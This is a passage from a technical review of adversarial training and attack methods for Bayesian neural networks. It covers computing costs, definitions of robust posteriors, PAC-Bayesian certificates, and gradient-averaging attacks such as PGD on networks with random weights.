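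Newer methods reduce the computation needed for adversarial training of point networks. *Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the first part of adversarial training with standard training, which cut computation by 8–25% with similar or better robustness. The method in *SORA* needs only 2 passes per update, compared with 11 for training with ten-step PGD. On CIFAR-10, it reached 43.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 46.2% for PGD training. The gap was much larger on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, where SORA reached 35.5% and PGD training 50.7%. These results are for point networks, and a one-step attack on a BNN has the added problem of a noisy gradient.

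### Memory

A mean-field posterior stores two numbers per weight, or about 22 million for ResNet-18. Training also stores a gradient for each number, and Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps two running averages for each. At four bytes per number, these take up about 176 megabytes for the point network and 352 for the mean-field BNN. Ten particles need ten copies of everything stored for the point network, or about 1.8 gigabytes.

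Bayes by Backprop learns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each weight, which doubles the parameters but not the computing. Because it sets $w = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, the data-fit gradient for $\mu$ equals the gradient for $w$, and the gradient for $\sigma$ is that value multiplied by $\epsilon$. One backward pass therefore gives both gradients, and the distance from the prior adds a small amount of arithmetic.

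Activations, the intermediate values that the network keeps for the backward computation, often take more memory than the parameters, and they grow with batch size. Extra attack steps do not increase memory use, because each step can reuse the space from the one before. *SORA* therefore lists the same memory scaling for ten-step PGD as for standard training. Running $M$ draws in parallel on one card saves time but multiplies activation memory by $M$. If memory is short, the draws can run one after another.

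### Noisier gradients, larger networks and more data

The worked example assumes that every method needs the same 39,100 updates. A BNN may need more, since its gradient contains noise from the weight draw as well as from the choice of minibatch. Averaging the gradient over ten independent weight draws takes ten times as much computation as using one, but reduces the typical error from the random weights only by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2.

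Liu and colleagues rely on the noise in the attack cancelling out over many PGD steps. For the weight update, they mention the local reparameterisation trick, which makes the gradient less noisy without more passes by sampling each layer's outputs instead of its weights, but they found plain Bayes by Backprop efficient enough. Their Gaussian prior also keeps noise down, because the distance between two Gaussians has an exact formula. A more elaborate prior would require estimating this distance from samples, which adds variance and slows convergence.

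The amount of computing each pass needs depends on the network, and robust learning works better with large ones. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) observed that the most robust networks were often very large and came from industrial laboratories with big computing budgets. They also found that extra computing improves adversarial training less than it improves standard training.

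Choosing network size and training data better can avoid some of the computation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), a point network with 79 million weights reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, about one percentage point more than an earlier network with 267 million. It was trained on seven synthetic images for every real one. This smaller network still has seven times as many weights as ResNet-18. A mean-field version would store 158 million numbers, and averaging over ten draws per attack step would multiply the already large amount of training computation.

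### Tuning and testing

Developers usually train a network many times before they settle on its design. A BNN adds settings to those of ordinary adversarial training. Liu and colleagues had to choose the width of the prior and a factor between 0 and 1 that weakens the penalty for distance from the prior. They needed this factor because the full penalty can be too strong for a small dataset or a large network. Trying every combination of three values for each setting takes nine runs. With $M = 10$, those runs use about 35.5 million passes, roughly 900 times as many as one run of standard training.

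Däubener and colleagues consider it infeasible to use many draws while comparing architectures and settings. They recommend an attack that needs less computation for the early comparisons and the strongest possible attack for training the final network. This saves a lot of computation, but it assumes that the settings that work best with the weaker attack also work well with the strongest one.

Settings that work well on one dataset can also fail on another. *SORA* reports that N-FGSM, a one-step method, reached 48.7% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 with its recommended step size, but only 18.8% on PathMNIST. Halving the step size raised accuracy on PathMNIST to 37.1% but lowered it on CIFAR-10 to 39.8%. Developers may also need to repeat runs at each setting, since Feng and colleagues found that robust accuracy at small radii depends heavily on the random seed.

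Testing for robustness requires further attacks, usually stronger than those used in training. Arce and colleagues tested with 50 steps of PGD, and Liu and colleagues used up to 1,000 to check that accuracy had levelled off. For a BNN, each step may again need several draws. Feng and colleagues used 40 steps with 10 draws each, or 400 gradients per image. A test set of 10,000 images then needs 4 million gradients, the same number as 80 epochs of standard training on 50,000 images. Testing at another radius takes another 4 million.

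*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports measured computing times for text models, which were not BNNs. The most demanding test of a model with about 3 billion weights took roughly 24 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor. Training the model took about 9 hours on four H100s, so the test used about two thirds as much processor time as the training.

### Prediction

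A point network classifies an input with one forward pass, whereas a BNN needs one for each weight draw it averages over. Published work uses between 10 and 100 draws. Liu and colleagues found that 10 to 20 were enough on a 143-class subset of ImageNet, and the number did not seem to depend on the strength of the attack. Däubener and colleagues used 50, and Feng and colleagues 100.

This computation recurs with every prediction for as long as the network is in use. If a weight update counts as three forward computations and an attack step as two, training the BNN with $M = 10$ in the worked example takes about a billion forward computations on single images. Prediction would take as many again after about 10 million images at 100 draws per prediction, or about 100 million images at 10 draws. The draws can run in parallel, so a user with enough hardware need not wait much longer for an answer.

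Arce and colleagues point out that an adversarially trained BNN predicts as fast as an ordinary one. They also examined a defence that leaves training unchanged and tries to infer the clean input behind a possibly attacked one. In its simplest form, this defence compares each new input with every training image under every weight draw. With the 60,000 training images of MNIST and 10 draws, each prediction takes 600,000 comparisons, and the whole training set has to remain available. For this reason, they concentrated their experiments on the defence that works during training.

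## What a robust posterior is

The prior, the likelihood and the data determine an ordinary posterior, so every method that approximates it has the same target. A robust posterior replaces the usual fit to the data with fit under the worst attack on the inputs. Because the weights are random, the worst attack can be defined in more than one way, so methods that approximate a robust posterior can have different targets. The choice of definition affects how many passes training takes and what it means to call the network robust.

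### Three worst cases

Let $q$ be the approximate posterior, $f(w, x)$ the prediction under weights $w$, and $\ell$ the loss on a prediction, so that $L(w, x, y) = \ell(f(w, x), y)$. The attacker may face each weight draw separately, the average loss of all the draws, or the loss of their averaged prediction:

$$\text{per draw:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(w, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

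$$\text{shared input:}\quad \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big[L(w, x+\delta, y)\big]$$

$$\text{averaged prediction:}\quad \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(\mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}[f(w, x+\delta)],\, y\big)$$

A model with one weight is enough to show how they differ. Suppose the model predicts $wx$, the posterior gives $w = 1$ and $w = -1$ equal probability, and the loss is the squared error. The input is 0, the target is 1 and the attack radius is 0.5. Without an attack, both values of $w$ give a prediction of 0, so the loss is 1.

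If the attacker can choose a separate input for each draw, it uses −0.5 against $w = 1$ and +0.5 against $w = -1$. Both draws then predict −0.5, so the loss is $1.5^2 = 2.25$. With a single input $\delta$ for both draws, the average loss is $\tfrac12(1-\delta)^2 + \tfrac12(1+\delta)^2 = 1 + \delta^2$, which reaches its maximum of 1.25 at either end of the allowed range. The averaged prediction is 0 for every input, so its loss is always 1.

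The three values always come in this order for the usual losses. An attacker who can pick a separate input for each draw can also pick the same one for all of them, so the per-draw value is at least as high as the shared one. The shared value is at least as high as the third whenever the loss is convex in the prediction, as squared error and negative log probability are. For squared error, the average loss at a given input exceeds the loss of the averaged prediction by the variance of the draws' predictions. In the example that variance is $\delta^2$, so the attacker raises the average loss entirely by making the draws' predictions differ.

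The per-draw value applies when the attacker sees the weights before choosing the input. The shared value applies when the attacker knows the posterior but not the draw, and the network answers with a single random draw. A BNN normally answers with its averaged prediction, so a higher value does not mean a stronger attack on the network in use. Feng and colleagues recommend attacking the loss of the averaged prediction rather than the average loss.

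| Worst case | Value in the example | Passes per update with ten attack steps |
|---|---|---|
| Per draw | 2.25 | 11 with one draw, 110 with ten |
| Shared input | 1.25 | 11 with one draw per step, 101 with ten |
| Averaged prediction | 1 | 101 with ten draws per step |

The per-draw attack holds one set of weights fixed throughout the search, so the gradient is exact for that draw. The shared attack takes the same compute if it uses one fresh draw per step, but its gradient is a noisy estimate. An attack on the averaged prediction needs several draws per step because, under the log loss, it gives more weight to draws under which the true label is more probable. With one draw per step, this weighting disappears and the attack targets the average loss instead.

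The choice also affects whether a BNN can be more robust than a point network. The per-draw value is an average of the draws' own robust losses, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest member, so by this measure some point network is always at least as robust as the whole posterior. A distribution can have an advantage only if its draws must share an input. In the example, either weight alone has a worst-case loss of 2.25, while the equal mixture has 1.25 or 1. A point model with $w = 0$ also achieves 1, because averaging the predictions of linear models is the same as averaging their weights. Deep networks are not linear in their weights, so their averaged prediction may be one that no single setting of the weights can produce.

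Training on the per-draw or the shared loss still makes sense for a network that predicts by averaging over weight draws, since both are upper bounds on the loss of the averaged prediction. But the per-draw bound can be loose. It penalises draws that are individually sensitive even if their errors would cancel in the average, and this cancellation is the main reason to expect a BNN to do better.

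All three definitions measure the loss on the true label, so a low worst-case loss does not guarantee sensible uncertainty when an attack targets the uncertainty itself, as in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*.

### The per-draw version as a generalised posterior

Putting the per-draw loss into the ELBO gives the objective

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\Big[\sum_i \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(w, x_i+\delta, y_i)\Big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w) \,\|\, p(w)\big).$$

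When $L$ is the negative log probability of the true label, the highest loss corresponds to the lowest probability. Define

$$q^*(w) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p(w) \prod_i \min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} p(y_i \mid x_i + \delta, w),$$

where $Z$ makes the distribution integrate to one. The objective then equals $\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*)$, so its maximum over all distributions is at $q = q^*$. The same argument shows that the ordinary ELBO leads to the ordinary posterior.

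The distribution $q^*$ is a Gibbs posterior, a generalised posterior that replaces the negative log likelihood with an arbitrary loss. In *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025) build their robust posterior this way. Although $q^*$ has the form of Bayes' rule, the factor for each example is not a likelihood, because its values over the possible labels need not sum to one.

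The logistic classifier from the FGSM example shows the shortfall. It gave the positive label a probability of 0.73, which the worst change within a radius of 0.1 lowered to 0.66. If the true label were negative, the attacker would change the input in the opposite direction, and the probability of the negative label would fall from 0.27 to 0.21. The two worst-case values sum to about 0.86 rather than 1 because each label has a different worst input.

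Rescaling the worst-case values to sum to one across the labels would produce a different posterior. Suppose one weight draw gives the true label a probability of 0.4 everywhere within the radius, while another gives it anything from 0.1 to 0.9 depending on the attack. The worst-case factors are 0.4 and 0.1, so the steady draw's factor is four times as large. For the sensitive draw, the worst-case value of the other label is also 0.1, so rescaling turns both values into 0.5. The steady draw's values already sum to one, so its factor stays at 0.4 and the sensitive draw now has the larger factor.

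Sabanayagam and colleagues acknowledge that their robust posterior is one of several possible. The derivation of Bayes' rule as an optimisation contains normalising constants for the likelihood and the posterior. Keeping or dropping each constant when adding the attack gives four versions, all of which reduce to the ordinary posterior when the attack radius is zero. Making the likelihood robust first and then normalising it is another option, and it leads back to standard Bayesian inference. They chose the version above because its loss is tractable, and left the others for future work.

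Without a true likelihood, $Z$ is no longer the probability of the data, so comparing models by $\log Z$ loses its usual justification. Probability theory also doesn't determine how much the attacked loss should count relative to the prior. But a sampler such as HMC only needs the value of $q^*(w)$ at a single $w$, up to the constant $Z$, and this can still be computed from the prior and the data, provided that the inner search finds the worst input.

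### When the attack depends on the posterior

With a shared input there is no such fixed target. If each training example has a single worst change $\delta_i^*$, the best distribution satisfies

$$q(w) \propto p(w) \exp\Big(-\sum_i L\big(w,\, x_i + \delta_i^*(q),\, y_i\big)\Big).$$

Here $q$ appears on both sides, because the worst shared input depends on which weights are probable.

In the one-weight example, suppose the posterior gives $w = 1$ a probability of 0.9. The worst shared input is then −0.5, where $w = 1$ has a loss of 2.25 and $w = -1$ has a loss of 0.25. If the posterior instead gives $w = -1$ a probability of 0.9, the worst input moves to +0.5 and the two losses swap. A weight's loss on the same training example therefore depends on the probabilities the posterior gives to the possible weights. A likelihood depends only on the weight being evaluated and the data, so no fixed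 likelihood can reproduce this.

Alternating between exact attacks and exact updates may never settle. Suppose the two weights have equal prior probability and the attacked input is −0.5. The update favours $w = -1$ by $e^2$, or about 7.4 to 1. The worst input then moves to +0.5, and the next update favours $w = 1$ by the same ratio. Attacks and updates balance when the posterior gives both weights equal probability and the attacker uses both inputs equally often, so that each weight has an average loss of 1.25. Gradient training takes small steps, which limits the swings.

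Liu and colleagues' mean-field method, which draws new weights at each attack step, belongs to this shared-input family. Approximating the ordinary posterior more closely does not necessarily solve a shared-input problem better, because the two problems have different optima.

### Linear regression, where the attack has a formula

In Bayesian linear regression, no search is needed to find the worst input. Let the prediction be $w \cdot x$ and the residual $r = y - w \cdot x$. A change $\delta$ turns the residual into $r - w \cdot \delta$. The furthest the attacker can shift it is

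$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} |w \cdot \delta| = \varepsilon \|w\|_*,$$

where $\|w\|_*$ is the dual norm, defined as the largest value of $w \cdot \delta$ when $\delta$ has norm at most one. The attacker can shift the residual in either direction and picks the one that increases its size, so the worst-case squared loss is

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \big(y - w \cdot (x+\delta)\big)^2 = \big(|y - w \cdot x| + \varepsilon \|w\|_*\big)^2.$$

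For an $L_2$ attack, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of $w$. For an $L_\infty$ attack, it is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, so the score in the FGSM example fell by the radius times that sum. For the one-weight model, the formula gives $(1 + 0.5)^2 = 2.25$.

Sabanayagam and colleagues treat the $L_2$ case. With Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, their robust posterior is

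$$q_\varepsilon(w) \propto p(w) \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(|y_i - w \cdot x_i| + \varepsilon\|w\|_2\big)^2\Big).$$

Expanding the square gives the ordinary squared error plus $2\varepsilon|r|\,\|w\|_2$ and $\varepsilon^2\|w\|_2^2$. The last term shrinks the weights as a Gaussian prior would, but it appears once for every training example, so its influence does not diminish as the dataset grows. The middle term penalises large weights most on examples the model fits badly.

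The attacked Gaussian factor is also not normalised. Its integral over all values of $y$ is $2\,(1 - \Phi(\varepsilon\|w\|_2/\sigma))$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The integral is 1 without an attack but only 0.32 when the radius times the length of $w$ equals the noise's standard deviation. Dividing by the integral would therefore remove part of the penalty on large weights.

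The absolute values make the robust posterior non-Gaussian, so the researchers sampled it with a self-tuning form of HMC. Their experiments took a few seconds to a few minutes on a laptop processor. They also extended the formula to other linear models with exponential-family likelihoods, including logistic regression and Poisson regression for counts. For these models, the worst input is at one of the two ends of a line segment through $x$ in the direction of $w$, and comparing the two ends shows which one it is.

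With a prior variance of one over the number of input variables, the robust posterior had a lower average loss under attack than the ordinary posterior on all seven regression datasets. The results are averages over five random seeds, with standardised data and a radius of 0.1 in both training and testing. The largest gain was on Abalone, where the negative log-likelihood fell from 1.254 to 1.218 under attack but rose from 1.159 to 1.173 on clean data. On Air Foil, the loss under attack fell only from 1.219 to 1.218, well within the variation between seeds.

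The prior can also provide some of this robustness. With a tighter prior variance of 0.01, the ordinary posterior did slightly better under attack than the robust posterior on two of the seven datasets, Air Foil and Auto MPG. The researchers nevertheless describe the robust posterior as consistently more robust. They did not include an adversarially trained point model, so the results show that training for robustness helps, but not whether keeping a distribution during that training adds to the benefit.

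### What the certificates guarantee

Sabanayagam and colleagues also derive generalisation certificates, which bound the expected loss on new data using only the training set and some assumed constants. They use PAC-Bayesian theory, which gives bounds for distributions over models. Their certificates cover the ordinary and the robust posterior, each under clean and attacked test data. When the robust posterior meets the same radius in testing as in training, the following holds with probability at least $1 - \beta$:

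$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim q_\varepsilon}\big[R_\varepsilon(w)\big] \le \frac{1}{n}\log\frac{1}{Z_\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{n}\log\frac{1}{\beta} + \frac{s^2}{2(1-c)}.$$

$R_\varepsilon(w)$ is the expected loss under attack on a new example, and $Z_\varepsilon$ is the normalising constant of the robust posterior. The first term combines the attacked training loss with the distance from the prior. The constants in the last term are

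$$c = \frac{2\sigma_p^2(\sigma_x^2 + \varepsilon^2)}{\sigma^2}, \qquad s^2 = 2\Big(c(d-1) + 1 + \frac{\sigma_x^2\|w^*\|^2}{\sigma^2}\Big),$$

where $\sigma_p^2$ is the prior variance, $\sigma_x^2$ the average squared length of an input, $d$ the number of input variables and $w^*$ the true weights. The result requires $c < 1$, which limits how wide the prior can be. The user must also know or assume the length of the true weights.

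The last term does not shrink as the training set grows. The researchers' synthetic test used $d = 5$, a noise variance of 1/9, a prior variance of 0.01 and a squared length of 0.5 for the true weights. With these values, if the average squared input length is 1 and the radius is 0.1, the last term is about 7.6. The true weights would have an expected loss under attack of about 0.7, leaving out a constant that depends on the noise. The researchers acknowledge that their bounds may look conservative, and describe them as the first rigorous PAC-Bayesian bounds for adversarial robustness.

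The certificate for the ordinary posterior under attack has an extra term:

$$\frac{d\,\varepsilon^2\sigma_p^2}{\sigma^2 - 2n\varepsilon^2\sigma_p^2}.$$

The certificate applies only when its denominator is positive, which at the same settings is true only up to about 555 training examples. The robust posterior has no such restriction when the training and testing radii match.

The published form of the robust certificate also seems to contain an algebraic slip. It replaces $\log(1/Z_\varepsilon)$ with an explicit upper bound that involves $k = 1 + 2n\varepsilon^2\sigma_p^2/\sigma^2$, but one term has the factor $1/k$ where the derivation gives $k$, so the printed bound is too small. The version with $Z_\varepsilon$ is unaffected.

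### A random attacker

*A unifying Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) models uncertainty about the attacker, instead of assuming a worst-case attacker who always finds the most damaging input. It represents the attack as a channel $p(x' \mid x, w)$, a probability distribution over the altered input $x'$ given the clean input $x$ and the weights $w$. The channel can be Gaussian noise, a standard attack with noise added to its output, a mixture of several attacks, or a neural network trained to generate attacks.

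For the defence during training, they assume that the label depends on the altered input. Averaging over the channel gives the training-time likelihood

$$r_w(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid x', w)\, p(x' \mid x, w)\, dx',$$

and the robust posterior is

$$p_R(w \mid D) \propto p(w) \prod_i r_w(y_i \mid x_i).$$

Unlike the worst-case factor, this is a true likelihood, because an average of probability distributions is itself a probability distribution. Suppose the attacker of the logistic classifier above uses each of the two extreme inputs half the time, regardless of the label. The probability of the positive label is 0.66 at one input and 0.79 at the other, so its average is 0.73. The probability of the negative label averages 0.27, and the two averages sum to one.

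At prediction time, the network processes the input as usual and averages its outputs over weights drawn from the robust posterior. Exact inference would also update that posterior using the test input, because an input that may have been attacked carries some information about the weights.

### The Jensen step

The ELBO for this posterior contains the logarithm of an average over attacks:

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\Big[\sum_i \log \mathbb{E}_{x' \mid x_i, w}\big[p(y_i \mid x', w)\big]\Big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big).$$

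A single sampled attack gives an estimate of the average that is correct on average, but the logarithm of that estimate is too low on average. Arce and colleagues therefore move the logarithm inside:

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\Big[\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{x' \mid x_i, w}\big[\log p(y_i \mid x', w)\big]\Big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big).$$

By Jensen's inequality, the new objective never exceeds the old one. One weight draw, with one sampled attack per training example, now gives an unbiased estimate of the new objective. The gradient can pass through both random steps because the weights and the attack are each a differentiable function of fixed noise.

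The substitution changes the target. Suppose the attack leaves the true label with a probability of 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half. The original likelihood averages these to 0.5. The new objective averages their logarithms, which is equivalent to using the geometric mean, $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.3$, and so gives more weight to the attacks that succeed. With two labels, the other label also gets 0.3, so the factors sum to 0.6 rather than 1, as a true likelihood would. Arce and colleagues prove that the best unrestricted solution is a Gibbs posterior, so training again targets a generalised posterior even though the model began with a true likelihood.

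They also tested tighter bounds that use several sampled attacks per example. One sample gave comparable robustness with much less computation. They suspect that noise in the gradient matters more than the looseness of the bound.

### Adversarial training as a limiting case

This framework reduces to ordinary adversarial training when the channel puts all its probability on the worst input for the current weights, the prior is flat, and the most probable weight setting replaces the posterior. Maximising the posterior then means minimising the worst-case loss over the training set, as Mądry and colleagues do.

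Keeping the whole posterior and the worst-case channel gives the per-draw posterior of Sabanayagam and colleagues. The shared-input version does not fit, because the channel can depend on a single weight setting but not on the distribution over weights. Other defences fit if the generalised posterior includes an extra penalty that depends on the data. One example is TRADES, which penalises differences between the predictions on clean and attacked inputs.

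The implemented attacks do not match the model. The channel $p(x' \mid x, w)$ does not include the label, but the code computes attacks from the input, the weights and the true label, as adversarial training normally does. In the model the label depends on the altered input, so if the attack uses the label, the label and the altered input depend on each other. The factors then no longer sum to one, for the same reason as in the worst case. Arce and colleagues explicitly allow label-dependent attacks when they recover adversarial training, but the general formula does not cover them.

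### Defending at prediction time

The prediction-time defence of Arce and colleagues assumes that the true label depends on the clean input, which the attacker has hidden. With the training inputs $x_i$ as candidates for the clean input and $S$ weight draws, its simplest form is

$$p(y \mid x', D) \approx \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_i p(x' \mid x_i, w_s)\, p(y \mid x_i, w_s)}{\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_i p(x' \mid x_i, w_s)}.$$

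The prediction is a weighted vote. Training inputs that an attacker could more plausibly have turned into $x'$ count more, as do draws that fit $x'$ better. Arce and colleagues call this the online version. An offline version counts all draws equally. Randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's decisions over Gaussian noise around the input, is another limiting case. It assumes fixed weights, a Gaussian channel and no preference among clean inputs.

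The vote requires the value of $p(x' \mid x_i, w_s)$, which has a simple formula for Gaussian noise. We can generate examples with an attack like PGD, but we usually cannot calculate their probability density. Training-time defence only requires generating examples, so it can use PGD directly.

### Accuracy and timings on MNIST

Arce and colleagues tested the defences on MNIST with a small convolutional BNN trained by variational inference. The attacks had an $L_2$ radius of 2, enough to turn four pixels from black to white or to change all 784 by about 0.07. PGD ran for 50 steps.

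| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Negative log-likelihood under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% | 16.33 |
| Deterministic one-step attacks, half clean inputs | 87% | 14% | 14.90 |
| Noisy one-step attacks only | 84% | 58% | 5.62 |
| Noisy one-step attacks, half clean inputs | 96% | 67% | 3.56 |
| Mixture of attacks | 97% | 70% | 2.88 |
| Learned attacks, half clean inputs | 96% | 60% | 4.64 |
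| Prediction-time, online | 89% | 81% | 4.10 |
| Prediction-time, offline | 87% | 77% | 10.71 |

The mixture uses lightly noised clean inputs 40% of the time and one-step attacks otherwise. Each attack has a radius of 1 and maximises one of three losses, chosen at random. The resulting network resisted attacks with many more steps at twice its training radius. The researchers attribute the improvement over deterministic training to modelling uncertainty about the attacker.

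The baseline is too weak to establish that. Mądry and colleagues' network trained on FGSM examples did not resist PGD on CIFAR-10, so 14% is unsurprising for deterministic one-step training. The noise may simply prevent the network from overfitting to one predictable attack. A network trained on multi-step PGD, the baseline in most work on robustness, would help to separate these explanations. The baseline also lost nine points of clean accuracy, and an attack on its entropy left it with 79% accuracy, compared with 89% for the undefended network. Even the undefended network is weak for MNIST, where Feng and colleagues trained small convolutional BNNs to more than 99% clean accuracy. All the networks were Bayesian, so the comparison cannot show whether a point network trained on the same noisy attacks would do as well.

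Results on other tasks are mixed. On a wine-quality regression task, PGD raised the undefended network's typical error from 0.75 to 15.19. Under the same attack, the error was 6.46 after deterministic one-step training and 1.09 after training on the mixture. But on California Housing, the mixture's error under PGD was 0.52, worse than the undefended network's 0.43. On CIFAR-10, the mixture reportedly did better than deterministic training, including with ResNet-18.

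The online defence had the highest accuracy under PGD on MNIST, but its computing time is hard to justify. On one Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics card, training on the mixture took 4.69 milliseconds per batch, against 2.48 for standard training. The online defence increased the time per prediction from 1.60 to 2,470 milliseconds, more than 1,500 times as long, even though it used only five weight draws and a random sample of 100 training images. One defended prediction therefore adds as much time as training on the mixture adds over about 1,100 batches. On the regression datasets, which have far fewer input values, the online defence made predictions only about five times slower.

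Bayesian Adversarial Learning, a sampling method from 2018, was one earlier attempt at a robust posterior. Arce and colleagues prove that no single joint distribution underlies its updates.

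## Finding adversarial examples for a network with random weights

An attacker looking for one input change that raises a BNN's average loss usually estimates that average from weight draws. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, gave the standard recipe for defences that randomly transform the input, which is to average the gradient over several random transformations at every attack step. The same recipe works for random weights, and less expensive attacks take fewer draws or none. With ten steps and ten draws, the main options compare as follows:

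| Attack | Steps | Draws per step | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM at the posterior mean | 1 | none | 1 |
| One-draw PGD | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Averaged FGSM | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Averaged PGD | 10 | 10 | 100 |

### One gradient at the posterior mean

The least expensive attack treats the BNN as a point network. Däubener and colleagues call their version MEAN. It sets every weight to its posterior mean and runs FGSM:

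```
w     ← posterior mean
g     ← gradient of L(w, x, y) with respect to x
x_adv ← x + ε · sign(g)
```

MEAN needs no draws, so its direction contains no noise, but it is biased. For independent weights with means $\mu_j$ and variances $\sigma_j^2$, a Taylor expansion gives

$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[\nabla_x L(w,x,y)\big] \approx \nabla_x L(\mu,x,y) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \sigma_j^2\, \frac{\partial^2}{\partial w_j^2} \nabla_x L(\mu,x,y).$$

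MEAN uses the first term and leaves out the second, which grows with the posterior variances. It therefore approximates the average well when the draws are similar, but may approximate it poorly when they differ a lot. But a BNN can have an advantage over a point network only when its draws differ.

Däubener and colleagues measured the error on a BNN trained on MNIST, using the average gradient over 100 draws as the reference. For 1,000 test images, the MEAN gradient matched the sign of the reference in about 70% of entries, compared with 50% for guessing. Averages over 1, 5 or 10 draws matched it less often than MEAN did, so the noise in even ten draws caused more sign errors than the bias of MEAN.

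### Why one draw gives a poor direction

The gradient for one weight draw is the average gradient $g$ plus noise with some covariance $\Sigma$. Averaging over $M$ independent draws reduces the covariance to $\Sigma/M$. In a space with many dimensions the noise is nearly perpendicular to $g$, so the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the average gradient is roughly

$$\cos \approx \frac{\|g\|}{\sqrt{\|g\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/M}},$$

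where $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances of the entries. For a small step of fixed $L_2$ length, a cosine of 0.5 means that the attack raises the average loss half as much as it would with the exact gradient.

Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, published measurements that allow a rough estimate of this cosine. Their variational BNN for FashionMNIST had an average gradient of length 0.52. The standard deviation across draws was about 0.032 for each of the 784 entries, which gives the noise a typical length of 0.88. They also trained an infinite mixture, a network of the same design whose training objective fits the averaged prediction to the labels and so lets the draws differ more. Its average gradient had a length of 0.50 and its noise a length of about 2.7. Putting these averages into the formula gives:

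| Draws averaged | Cosine, BNN | Cosine, infinite mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

The number of draws that an attack needs therefore depends on the network. Ten draws give a good attack direction for the BNN, but for the infinite mixture they do no better than a single draw does for the BNN. Attacking both networks with the same number of draws will make the noisier one look more robust than it is.

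Däubener and Fischer also examined the number of draws the network uses at prediction time. When the attack used 100 draws, the BNN's accuracy was 35.8% if it predicted from one draw and 36.5% if it averaged 100. They argue that the network's randomness offers some protection even against an attacker with unlimited draws, because the attack direction never quite matches the gradient of the network that makes the prediction. However, their derivation also shows that a gradient based on few draws is longer, which offsets its wider angle to the attack direction. If the scores are linear in the input, the attack lowers the margin of the true label by the same amount on average, however many draws the network uses to predict.

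### One-draw PGD and averaged PGD

PGD on a BNN repeats the noisy gradient estimate at every step. The following version is for an $L_\infty$ radius:

```
x_adv ← x + random change within ±ε
repeat K times:
    g ← 0
    repeat M times:
        w ← new draw from the approximate posterior
        g ← g + (gradient of L(w, x_adv, y) with respect to x_adv) / M
    x_adv ← x_adv + α · sign(g)
    x_adv ← clip x_adv to the range x − ε to x + ε
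```

Liu and colleagues use one-draw PGD ($M = 1$). Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, proposed averaged PGD because the gradient from a single draw can point in an unrepresentative direction. Blaas and Roberts found that steps using the sign of the averaged gradient were consistently stronger than steps using the gradient itself. An attacker can target the loss of the averaged prediction instead of the average loss by averaging the $M$ probabilities and then differentiating the logarithm of the result.

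PGD that draws new weights at every step already averages over the weights to some extent, because its steps add up. Suppose a pixel's gradient has a mean 0.3 times its standard deviation across draws. If the noise is Gaussian, one draw gives the correct sign 62% of the time, and an average over ten draws gives it 83% of the time. If the mean gradient stays the same throughout the attack, ten one-draw steps move the pixel a net 2.4 steps in the right direction on average, and ten steps with ten draws each move it 6.6. But the ten-draw attack computes 100 gradients. With that many, one-draw PGD could take 100 steps and move the pixel a net 24, which at ordinary step sizes is more than enough to reach the edge of the allowed range.

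Optimisation theory supports the same conclusion. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) treats the attack as a stochastic optimisation problem, in which less gradient noise means faster convergence. In standard bounds for smooth concave objectives, one part of the error shrinks with the number of steps $K$, and the part due to noise shrinks with the square root of the total number of draws, $KM$, so for a fixed total, extra steps are at least as useful as extra draws per step. The loss of a deep network is not concave, so these bounds are only a guide.

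Experiments on other random defences partly support this. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) attacked a classifier that rotates each image by a random angle. An attack with ten steps, each averaged over five random draws, fooled it on all 1,000 test images, and so did an attack with 50 steps of one draw each. They also repeated published attacks on five other random defences, this time without averaging. For one defence, 200 steps of one draw each succeeded as often as the original attack, which had used 1,000 steps of 30 draws each. All these attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time, which left little room for averaging to show an advantage. They also found that averaging helps when a defence is random enough.

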